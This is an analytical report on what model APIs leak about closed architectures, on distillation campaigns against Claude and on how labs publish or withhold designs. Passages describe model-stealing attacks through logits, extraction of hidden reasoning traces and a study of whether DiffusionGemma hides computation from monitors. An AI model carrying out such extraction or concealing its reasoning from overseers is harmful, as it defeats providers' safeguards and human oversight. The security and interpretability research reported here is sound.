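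When Epoch later tested newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra still had strong curvature, and GPT-6 Sol behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6.1 Sol took longer than GPT-6 Sol to respond at 50,000 tokens (2.3 seconds against 1.3) and less time at 850,000 (15.1 against 17.4), and its γ was 59% lower. Faster chips alone would not explain this, because they should also have lowered β, and Epoch's figures imply that β rose from about 9.6 to 11.7. OpenAI may have changed the model's attention or how its servers divide up long prompts.

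That uncertainty applies to the whole study, which can't separate a model's design from the system that serves it. The time to first token includes the upload, the queue, the choice of server and the return trip as well as the model's computation. α includes only the delays that are the same for every prompt, not those that depend on length. For example, a provider could put more chips to work on longer prompts, which would flatten the curve of a model with full attention. A nearly straight line also doesn't identify one design, since linear attention, sparse attention and a fixed attention window can all produce one.

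Some design changes would have no distinctive effect on these measurements. Running the same layers twice would raise β and γ together, but so would slower chips or a larger model, so the measurements can't show whether GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers.

Epoch concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made very different architectural choices for long prompts. The companies' programming tools are consistent with this. Anthropic's Claude Code gives Claude 5 models a million tokens of context by default, while OpenAI's Codex shortens a conversation before it reaches 272,000 tokens. But default settings and prices are also business decisions, so they add only a little evidence.

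Even if Epoch is right, a rival would learn only that Anthropic had avoided most of the computing demands of full attention, not which layers it had changed or how it had trained them. The hint is also less useful than it would once have been, because developers of open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 already use linear attention in most layers, and anyone can study how they did it.

### What output scores revealed about width

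In March 2024, two teams showed that outsiders could sometimes recover the exact width of a model whose design was undisclosed. The width, or hidden dimension, is how many numbers make up a token's hidden state.

The hidden state *h* typically has a few thousand numbers. To score every token in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, the model multiplies *h* by a fixed matrix *W*:

$$\text{scores} = W h$$

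If the hidden state *h* has *d* numbers, the matrix *W* that turns it into scores has *d* columns, and every list of scores is a weighted sum of those columns. If the hidden state had two numbers, every list of 100,000 scores would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. The scores therefore lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions, however long the list is. People who can see enough of the scores can work out how many dimensions that space has, and so learn the model's width.

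In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found widths of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were correct. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the whole final matrix for less than $20, up to a mathematical transformation that can't be determined from outputs alone. They estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo would cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version, but did not try it.

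Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of about 4,096. Their raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they settled on 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted responses could only raise the measurement. Their figure is therefore an informed guess. Carlini's team had the exact number but agreed not to publish it.

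Knowing a model's width narrows down its size but doesn't determine it. Finlayson and colleagues reasoned that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token, though its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts. They thought that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to earlier layers, whose weights have a less simple relationship to the scores.

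OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team warned them, to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested limiting two features, one that shows users the scores of the most likely tokens and another that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Both features have ordinary uses. For example, developers adjust scores to keep a model from using certain words. Finlayson and colleagues warned that removing the ability to adjust scores could make an API much less useful.

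They would have preferred providers to leave the scores visible, because the space the scores occupy also works as a signature for the model. Customers could use it to detect when a provider had changed a model without telling them, or when a company was passing off someone else's open-weight model as its own. A lab that restricts scores to hide a number with little commercial value also takes this check away from its customers.

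*What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores available through a standard API were enough to predict, with better-than-chance accuracy, details of the input that the user had not asked about. This is a privacy problem, but it does not help a competitor work out the model's design.

### What caching revealed about one OpenAI model

Providers often keep a prompt's KV cache so that they can respond faster when another prompt begins the same way. The cache remains valid for a prompt with a different ending only if no token draws on later ones, as in a decoder-only model. If every token attended to the whole text, a new ending would change the cached values for all the earlier tokens. So if a provider's responses speed up when only the beginning matches, the model must be decoder-only.

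*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Some embedding models are decoder-only and others are not, so the result revealed something that OpenAI had not made public. The same result for a chat model would have revealed little new, since nearly all chat models are decoder-only.

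The study's main purpose was to protect privacy. Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. At seven of these, different customers shared a cache, so one customer could in principle tell from a fast response that another had recently sent a similar prompt. After the researchers alerted them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations. Ending the sharing fixes the privacy problem but doesn't hide the model's design, because customers can still observe the speed-up with their own prompts. To hide the design, the provider would have to stop caching or disguise its effect on response times.

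### Distillation copies behaviour without the design

A rival can use distillation to imitate a model without knowing its architecture. The rival trains its own model, called the student, on the other model's answers, and the student can have a completely different architecture. A lab can therefore keep its architecture secret and still lose much of the lead that the architecture helped it gain.

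Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of large-scale distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

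By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, and more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months. SenseTime had bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. A lab that detects every suspicious account can still lose data this way, because the questions come from ordinary users.

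Anthropic also reported that Alibaba had used Claude to help with research on model architectures. Alibaba could get this help without learning how Claude itself is built.

It is harder to say how much distillation has helped the labs accused of it. Anthropic can count requests on its servers, but it can't observe how much a rival's model improved because of them. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to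 the threat before they adopt new restrictions. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the answer. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI.

### How providers hide reasoning

According to Anthropic's statements in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the chain of thought is the most useful material for distillation. It shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore no longer show customers the raw text. According to *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, developers receive the answer, sometimes a summary of the reasoning, and an encrypted record that they can send back to the same provider but can't read. Mozilla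 AI, which published the article and is building an open alternative, objects that developers can't use this record with another company's model.

Encryption did not keep the reasoning secret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models at all three companies, and Anthropic reported that several of the labs it accused had also obtained Claude's reasoning. This text could give competitors hints about how a lab trains its models, but it only records a model solving problems and does not describe the network.

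In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new measures had cut the amount of harvested data by about 90 to 99%. The company had limited where customers could reuse encrypted reasoning, trained classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the estimate covers only Anthropic's own platform. Labs that gave up on Claude may have moved to another provider. Anthropic's September report described how Zhipu switched to a competitor's model and an older Claude model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

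### What the restrictions cost honest researchers

Providers' terms of service also typically forbid customers to reverse-engineer a model or use its outputs to train a competing one. These terms give a provider grounds to close accounts and perhaps to sue. They are unlikely to deter a lab already using stolen credit cards and false identities, so the people most likely to obey them are university researchers and independent evaluators with reputations to protect.

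Complying with providers can limit what researchers study and publish. Carlini's team attacked five production models, the only ones for which they could get permission in advance. They agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they deleted the data they had extracted. The researchers said OpenAI cooperated well, and the public learned about the weakness. But a provider that can refuse permission can also prevent research that would embarrass it. A broad ban on reverse engineering might even cover Epoch's study, which only timed ordinary paid requests.

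Technical defences can also affect researchers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million legitimate ones. This average probably understates the problem for people who study how models reason, because their questions look more like extraction attempts than a typical customer's do. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September. Anthropic intends to make repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but the charges would strain a small academic group's budget sooner than Alibaba's.

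Other measures restrict experiments directly. With some recent Claude models, API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain parts of a conversation that came before the model's reasoning. Distillers edit this material to extract the reasoning, but researchers may edit it to test whether a different instruction would have changed the model's answer. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because distillers had often posed as such users.

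Restricting scores can also make it harder for customers to check which model they are using. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the responses as the work of its own Kimi models. The signature that Finlayson and colleagues proposed could help customers detect this kind of substitution, but only if both companies let them see enough of the scores.

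Providers could reduce these drawbacks while keeping their defences against distillation. Carlini, Finlayson, Gu and Epoch learned a few facts about design, but their work produced no data that a competitor could use for training. Terms of service could permit such research if researchers report security weaknesses before publishing them, and still forbid anyone to collect outputs in bulk to train a rival model.

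## What a lab gains and loses by publishing

An API reveals little about a model's design, so a lab that publishes its architecture gives up a secret it could probably have kept for some months. In return it may get free engineering work, outside testing, more users and, in some cases, higher sales of another product. The value of these benefits depends mostly on how the lab makes its money.

### Getting software and chips ready

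A new architecture usually runs slowly at first because serving software, the programs that load a model and answer requests, relies on code tuned to particular operations and chips. Somebody has to write and tune new code for any unfamiliar operation. If a lab publishes a design early, outsiders can do some of this work before the lab's main model is ready.

In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that mixes full-attention and linear-attention layers. vLLM (2025), an open-source serving project, describes how its engineers changed the way its program divides up memory so that the growing cache of the full-attention layers and the fixed-size summary of the linear ones would fit into blocks of the same size. They took code for the linear layers from the open project Flash Linear Attention, whose developers reviewed the result and improved its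 numerical accuracy. IBM engineers worked on memory management, and Red Hat engineers tuned the mixture-of-experts code. Red Hat (2025) credits part of the launch-day support to earlier work on other hybrid models, so Alibaba also benefited from what others had already published.

Alibaba then used the hybrid design in its models from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8. In August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which is 30 times the size of Qwen3-Next. vLLM (2026) reported that the model ran on launch day without changes to support its architecture, and that NVIDIA and AMD had helped write faster code on top of the existing support.

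Two weeks later the Qwen team released another preview, of the Qwen4 architecture. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), by LMSYS, the group behind a second serving program, SGLang, describes the architecture's new parts, including a form of sparse attention and a table of 51 billion parameters in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. SGLang's developers moved this table from the graphics processors (GPUs) to the server's ordinary memory. In their test, that cut the weights on each GPU from 84 to 60 gibibytes and made room for 79% more cached text, with almost no change in speed. If Qwen4 keeps the table, Alibaba will have a working way to store it outside GPU memory before it releases the model.

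DeepSeek also introduced its sparse attention in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. By February 2026, vLLM could run V3.2 on two of NVIDIA's GB300 chips by storing its weights as 4-bit numbers, whereas the 8-bit version needed four (vLLM, 2026). But a preview prepares outsiders only for the features that it shares with the later model. DeepSeek-V4, which followed in April, also compresses its cache in new ways, and SGLang's developers built a new storage system for it (LMSYS, 2026).

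The work continued after V4's release. According to PyTorch, engineers from SGLang and NVIDIA made V4-Pro five times as fast between April and June. That figure compares June's software using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check, with April's software without it. In the same mode and at the same response speed, the gains were 2.1 to 2.9 times. Even doubling each chip's output lets a host serve the same traffic with half as many chips. Outsiders have also adapted the model to hardware that a lab might neglect. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) covers the H20, a chip that many companies still use although it can't do 4-bit arithmetic directly.

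Reports of faster code often describe a single operation, so the whole model may speed up much less. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, new code made one step of the network 2.05 times as fast on an NVIDIA chip, but total output in a realistic test rose by only 7.6% because the model spends most of its time on other steps.

A lab may not have to publish its architecture to get help from outside engineers. Engineers must see the design before launch to support it on launch day, so a well-funded lab could show it to chip makers under a confidentiality agreement and never release it. But publishing also attracts engineers the lab never approached, who work for free. The lab saves money only if it uses their improvements, which takes extra work for a company like DeepSeek that runs its own private serving software.

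### Testing and improving the design

People who run a published model on different hardware find errors that its developers may have missed. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, SGLang scaled some numbers incorrectly, which corrupted DeepSeek-V4's drafts during speculative decoding. In one run, a one-line correction raised the share of drafts the main model accepted from 0.57 to 0.70.

Outsiders also test how far they can simplify a model. The company Inferact compressed much of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B to 4-bit numbers so that it fits on one server instead of two. The compressed version scored 92.2% on a mathematics competition, against 87.8% for the 8-bit version. The difference is four answers out of 90 and is probably due to chance. The result suggests compression did not obviously harm the model's mathematics, but it is weak evidence about other tasks, such as working with long documents.

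Improvements to the architecture are rarer because someone has to train a model to test them. The American start-up Arcee AI tested one in Trinity Large, an open model with about 400 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, an existing method for spreading tokens among 256 expert networks failed in early runs. It made corrections of the same size regardless of how uneven the load was, and some experts fell out of use. Arcee's replacement made larger corrections for larger imbalances, and training then stayed stable. But the team was short of time and introduced five other fixes at once, so this run doesn't show how much the new method contributed. Other labs that use the old method can now check for the same problem and try Arcee's remedy.

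Labs can also learn from each other's variations on a design. Both DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use hyper-connections, which replace the single path between layers with several parallel ones. Alibaba added gates that adjust how much the model reads from each path. DeepSeek can now study that change and adopt it if it works.

### Attracting users and researchers

Moonshot AI gained users after it opened its models. Webster and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, write that its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the weights of later ones. American programmers gradually took up Kimi because it was good at coding and cheap. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, about a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to Chinese press reports cited in CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue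 tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). The later models were also much better than the first, so openness can't explain all of this growth.

Open models are now widely used. Mozilla reported that DeepSeek overtook Google on 3 August 2026 in weekly requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla's survey of developers found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure (27%), while 17% complained about the models' performance. Serving software that lowers those costs could also bring a lab more users.

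There is less evidence that publication attracts researchers. The figures on departures from Google DeepMind are consistent with the idea but don't establish it. Lambert, who has helped to build several open models, lists career prospects among his reasons for doing so, because he wasn't an AI insider when he started and open work set him apart. This is only one person's account, but it suggests that publishing may matter most to researchers who aren't yet well known.

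### Selling more of something else

A company can profit from giving a model away if people need another of its products to use it. Lambert gives this as a reason large companies support open models. He says they want to "commoditize their complements", which means making the things customers buy alongside their product cheap and plentiful.

NVIDIA is the clearest case because every large model needs chips. It offered Qwen3-Next through its hosted service and as a package for customers' servers, and its engineers have tuned several other labs' models for its hardware. NVIDIA also publishes its own Nemotron models, and when another company hosts one on NVIDIA's chips, NVIDIA still makes a sale. The motive of selling chips is an inference from NVIDIA's business, though a fairly safe one.

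Even NVIDIA can gain only so much this way. An architecture that halves the computation per token halves the number of chips needed for the same traffic, so chip sales rise only if usage more than doubles. Some of the extra sales will go to competitors such as AMD, which prepared its own chips for Qwen3.8. Apple also stands to gain from other companies' models. According to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), Meta worked with Apple so that its Muse Spark Open model would run on two linked Mac Studio computers.

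Alibaba sells cloud computing, which gives it a similar incentive, but a weaker one because a customer who likes Qwen can rent computers from any cloud company. Alibaba Cloud's announcement of Qwen3-Next pointed readers to the free weights, its own hosted service and NVIDIA's hosted service. A lab that earns money only from access to its models has even less to gain from open release, because it would be giving away its main product.

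### Losing revenue to other hosts

Companies that specialise in hosting open models have become very large. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The comparison uses figures from different months and doesn't measure revenue, and Fireworks hosts models from many labs. But Fireworks' volume shows that developers of open models can't assume that customers will come to them rather than to a hosting company.

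Hosts also avoid the cost of training. Arcee spent about $20 million on Trinity, roughly half the venture capital it had raised. A preview version then processed 3.37 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in two months. If Arcee made a profit of 10 cents per million tokens, it would need to serve 200 trillion tokens to recover the $20 million, which would take about ten years at the preview's pace. Usage may grow, but Trinity's Apache 2.0 licence allows any company to host the model and keep the proceeds.

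Moonshot has tried to recover some of this money through its licence. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the Kimi K2 licence asked large companies only to display the model's name, whereas K3's requires larger hosts to enter into a separate agreement. Companies that only build the model into their own products don't need this agreement, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. In August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of K3 revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The talks were at an early stage and the companies had not yet agreed how to audit token use, according to Outlook Business, which carried the story.

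A rough calculation shows what such a deal could bring in. Moonshot and most of the other hosts on OpenRouter charge $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If a host sells a trillion tokens, nine-tenths of them input, its customers pay

$$900{,}000 \times \$3 + 100{,}000 \times \$15 = \$4.2 \text{ million}$$

and a 30% share gives Moonshot $1.26 million without any spending on chips. Moonshot would earn more by serving those customers itself only if its profit margin were above 30%. It would also need enough chips, and it had so few in July that it paused new sign-ups. For a lab short of hardware, other hosts can therefore add revenue if the licence makes them pay. Webster and Xu warn that the contracts also give US regulators more ways to restrict K3.

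DeepSeek has no such income from hosts because its MIT licence doesn't require them to pay. On 16 August it raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Any host that can run the model for less is free to undercut DeepSeek.

### Giving rivals the design for good

Publishing a preview lets rivals study the design sooner. Alibaba released Qwen3-Next in September 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, so the preview gave rivals about five extra months to study the hybrid. In the earlier illustration, with a compute multiplier of 1.25 and $4 billion a year of affected spending, those months would be worth up to $333 million to them. The real figure is probably much lower because code for this kind of linear attention was already public, and Alibaba's own loss would be smaller still.

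A lab that shares its design early gives up some of its lead over rivals in return for engineering work from outsiders. This trade looks best when the idea is already known but the new operation is hard to run efficiently. If the idea is new and existing software can run it easily, rivals could adopt it quickly and outsiders would have little to contribute, so the trade looks worst in that case.

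A lab can't reverse a decision to publish. When Moonshot tightened its licence for K3, earlier Kimi models remained available on the old terms. Meta still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 on its developer site beside the newer models it sells. Old weights lose value as better models appear, but a design can stay useful much longer. Alibaba has kept its pattern of three layers of linear attention to one of full or sparse attention from Qwen3.5 to its Qwen4 preview, so a rival that learned the pattern from an old model still knows part of the current design.

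### How four labs have changed their policies

Labs with different businesses have reached different decisions, and some have changed their minds within months.

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Model | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 24 April | DeepSeek | V4 | Open weights, MIT licence |
| 27 July | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Open weights after 11 days of API-only access; large hosts need an agreement |
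| 10 August | Meta | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 12 August | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Open weights, the first for a model of its flagship class |
| 12 October | Meta | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October | Meta | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open weights; large hosts need an agreement |

Meta has changed course most often. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had to be careful about what it released because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Muse Spark then became Meta's first AI model without open weights. In its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta said that changes to the model's architecture, optimisation and data had cut the computation needed to match Llama 4 Maverick by more than a factor of ten, but it gave no reason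 for withholding the weights.

Others have suggested reasons for the change. City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) attributes it partly to Meta's concern about unauthorised use of Llama's architecture. Meta's launch post doesn't mention this concern, and Meta had published that architecture itself. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* cites the need to earn a return on heavy spending. That explanation fits Meta's next step, described in *Meta Sparks A Price War*, which was to open its first paid model API with Muse Spark 1.1. Free weights for the same model would have competed with the API.

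Zuckerberg explained his return to open releases in an essay in August. He argued that advanced AI should be "broadly distributed" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026) and that the United States needed open models to compete with China. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds a practical reason, that Meta's new AI lab was now up and running. Fortune (2026) saw other motives, including regaining momentum and reassuring investors. Muse Glimmer, the model Meta released with the essay, posed little threat to its paid service. It is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026).

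In October Meta decided to keep its best models closed and release a less advanced one. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening its most advanced technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The security reason is easy to understand, but the performance reason could mean that Meta wants to sell its strongest model. Meta arranged outside hosting for Muse Spark Open, and The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* names seven API platforms that offered it. Lambert notes that the model's licence sets the same $20 million revenue threshold for hosts as Kimi K3's.

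Alibaba moved in the other direction, releasing its flagship openly after experimenting with offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. Webster and Xu interpret that experiment as a way to earn revenue and accustom customers to Alibaba's platform. vLLM's announcement of the open flagship doesn't explain the change, but competition from Kimi K3, released 16 days earlier, may have played a part. The release also revealed little new about the model's architecture, which Alibaba had already published with Qwen3.5. Even in compressed form, the model needs at least one large server, so few customers can host it themselves, and the others may still pay Alibaba to run it.

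DeepSeek has kept the most permissive terms of the four. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the lab followed the April release with open updates on 31 July and 13 August that included a draft model for speculative decoding, which gave hosts a way to serve V4 faster. City News Service says DeepSeek and other Chinese labs believe AI creates more value when others can build on it, though this is the outlet's summary of their strategy rather than DeepSeek's own explanation.

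Moonshot has tightened its commercial terms but still discloses its model's design. It released K3's weights with a 47-page report on how it trained the model, what went wrong and how to run it, including details of its attention code. The new licence may let Moonshot collect a share from companies that host K3, but it earns Moonshot nothing from a rival that uses the report's ideas in its own model.

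## Publishing part: simplified versions and withheld optimisations

Kimi K3's licence can't stop a rival from using the ideas in Moonshot's report. A lab that wants some benefits of openness while giving away less can publish only part of what it has. Labs have done this in five main ways.

| What the lab publishes | Cases | What it leaves out | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smaller open relative of a closed model | DiffusionGemma, gpt-oss | The closed model and its design | Inspect, change and retrain the small model |
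| A paper without weights | Titans, Nested Learning | The trained models | Write and train their own version |
| Weights and a technical report | DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 | Training data and the full training code | Run the model, alter its parts, copy its design |
| Separate optimisation components | DeepSeek's code releases of 2025 | The complete serving engine | Build the components into other serving software |
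| A measured result | OpenAI's loss figures | The method, the test data and the computation used | Follow the lab's progress without being able to check or copy it |

### A smaller open relative of a closed model

Google builds its open Gemma models from the same research as its closed Gemini models. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025 with gpt-oss, released in versions with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Both companies published weights and layer sizes but withheld the training data. OpenAI said that gpt-oss's post-training, the stage that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions and reason, resembled that of its closed model o4-mini. OpenAI didn't publish o4-mini's architecture, so outsiders can't compare the two designs.

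Even a small open model related to a lab's main models can give rivals a useful technique. OpenAI's gpt-oss code limits how large certain values in the feed-forward networks can grow. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI for this kind of limit and reports that it helped keep the training of both V4 models stable.

Google's DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, so its architecture differs from that of most models in use. Google had offered an earlier text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, only through its own service. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active at a time. Google made it by retraining Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, with less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original.

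DiffusionGemma begins with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens. In each pass, it estimates how likely every possible token is at every position. The software keeps the tokens at the positions where the model is most certain, puts new random tokens everywhere else, and runs the model again. It stops when the predictions are confident and no longer changing, or after 48 passes. The average is about 12, so each pass produces about 20 finished tokens. On one NVIDIA H100 chip a pass takes 13.56 milliseconds, which gives

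$$\frac{19.74 \text{ tokens}}{0.01356 \text{ seconds}} \approx 1{,}456 \text{ tokens per second}$$

Gemma 4 reaches 204 on the same chip, or 303 with speculative decoding. DiffusionGemma's extra speed comes with lower accuracy. It scored 69.1% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Gemma 4 scored 88.3%.

Google released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, together with the sampling settings, code for two serving programs and a toolkit for further training. It demonstrated the toolkit on Sudoku. The original model solved no puzzles, but after Google trained a small set of added parameters on example puzzles, the model solved 84.4%. Google used two A100 chips for this kind of training, a setup many university groups could afford.

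Open weights also let researchers study whether the new architecture hides a model's reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines what the model carries from one pass to the next: the canvas, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't read directly. The longest chain of hidden computation could be 28.6 times as long as in Gemma 4 if these lists are uninterpretable, but is only 1.1 times as long if people can interpret them.

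To find out, the researchers rebuilt each list using only the tokens to which the model gave a probability above 3%. The model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests held up. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 real user prompts. Even in the first passes, more than 85% of these tokens either appeared in the final text at or near the same position or were similar in meaning to one that did. The lists therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the text.

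Engels and colleagues also tested how well a monitor could identify what had influenced a model by reading everything the model wrote. The monitor did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This result is only partly reassuring, because the answers spanned many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. The team also had to omit several datasets, including one on which DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

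The researchers found reasoning within a single canvas that the finished text doesn't show. They asked the model to continue a sequence of numbers and to write "Gold" in place of any number ending in 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the number, used it to calculate later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold".

The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in a favourable answer, but anyone can repeat their experiments on the released weights. They mention a separate study by Asaria and colleagues that examined the order in which DiffusionGemma's token predictions reach high confidence. Outsiders couldn't do either kind of study on Gemini Diffusion.

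### A paper without weights

Google researchers have also published designs without any trained model. In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni proposed a memory that keeps learning while the model reads. The memory is a small neural network *M* inside the larger one. At each token, the model checks how badly *M* predicts the token's value from its key and adjusts the weights of *M* to reduce the error:

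$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

Here ℓ is the prediction error for the current token *x*, and θ sets how strongly the memory responds to that error. A surprising token produces a large error and therefore a large change to the memory. η controls how much of the previous adjustment carries over, and α controls how much the memory forgets.

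The paper gives these equations, three ways of connecting the memory to attention, and results for models with up to 760 million parameters. Behrouz and colleagues released no weights or code with it, but said they intended to release the code. In 2025 Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues followed it with *Nested Learning*, which treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. They tested the idea on a design called Hope. Neither paper says whether Gemini uses any of this.

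A rival with a large budget gains the most from such a paper, because it can test the idea at a scale the paper didn't reach. Smaller groups can write their own version, but they have to guess at whatever the text leaves unclear. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri rebuilt Titans for *Titans Revisited* (2025) and reported that the missing code and ambiguous description made this harder. In their tests, the memory improved on attention alone, but the full model didn't always beat established alternatives. These results only partly check the original paper's claims, because that paper covered time series forecasting but not the other two tasks they used, making recommendations and filling in missing words. An auditor gains the least from this form of release, because there is no model to examine.

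### Weights and a report without the data

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much more. For its V4 models, DeepSeek gives settings that a team would otherwise have to find by experiment. For the smaller model, Flash, these include 43 layers, batches of up to 75.5 million tokens, a peak learning rate of 0.00027, and the text lengths used at successive stages of training.

The V4 report also describes problems in training. The loss sometimes jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. One remedy was to have the router choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's weights. This makes training about 20% slower while it is switched on, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump. DeepSeek published the method while admitting that it didn't fully understand why it worked.

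The report is much less specific about data. DeepSeek says it used more than 32 trillion tokens of mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other material, and filtered out automatically generated web pages, but it doesn't list the sources or give proportions. Outsiders can build the same network, but they can't repeat the training run or trace strange behaviour to the text that may have caused it.

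Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in two steps. On 16 July 2026, its *Kimi K3* (2026) announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, named the main parts of the architecture, and said that each token uses 16 of 896 experts. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot had not yet disclosed the number of active parameters, the training data and methods, or the licence.

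Most of this became public with the weights on 27 July, but the data did not. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the release, summarises the training methods in Moonshot's report. Moonshot lengthened the training texts in four stages, from 8,000 tokens to a million. It then trained nine specialist models, for different subjects and levels of effort, and distilled them into one. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, called the licence a modified MIT licence, but Willison points out that the licence no longer uses that name and that Moonshot itself calls the model "open weight".

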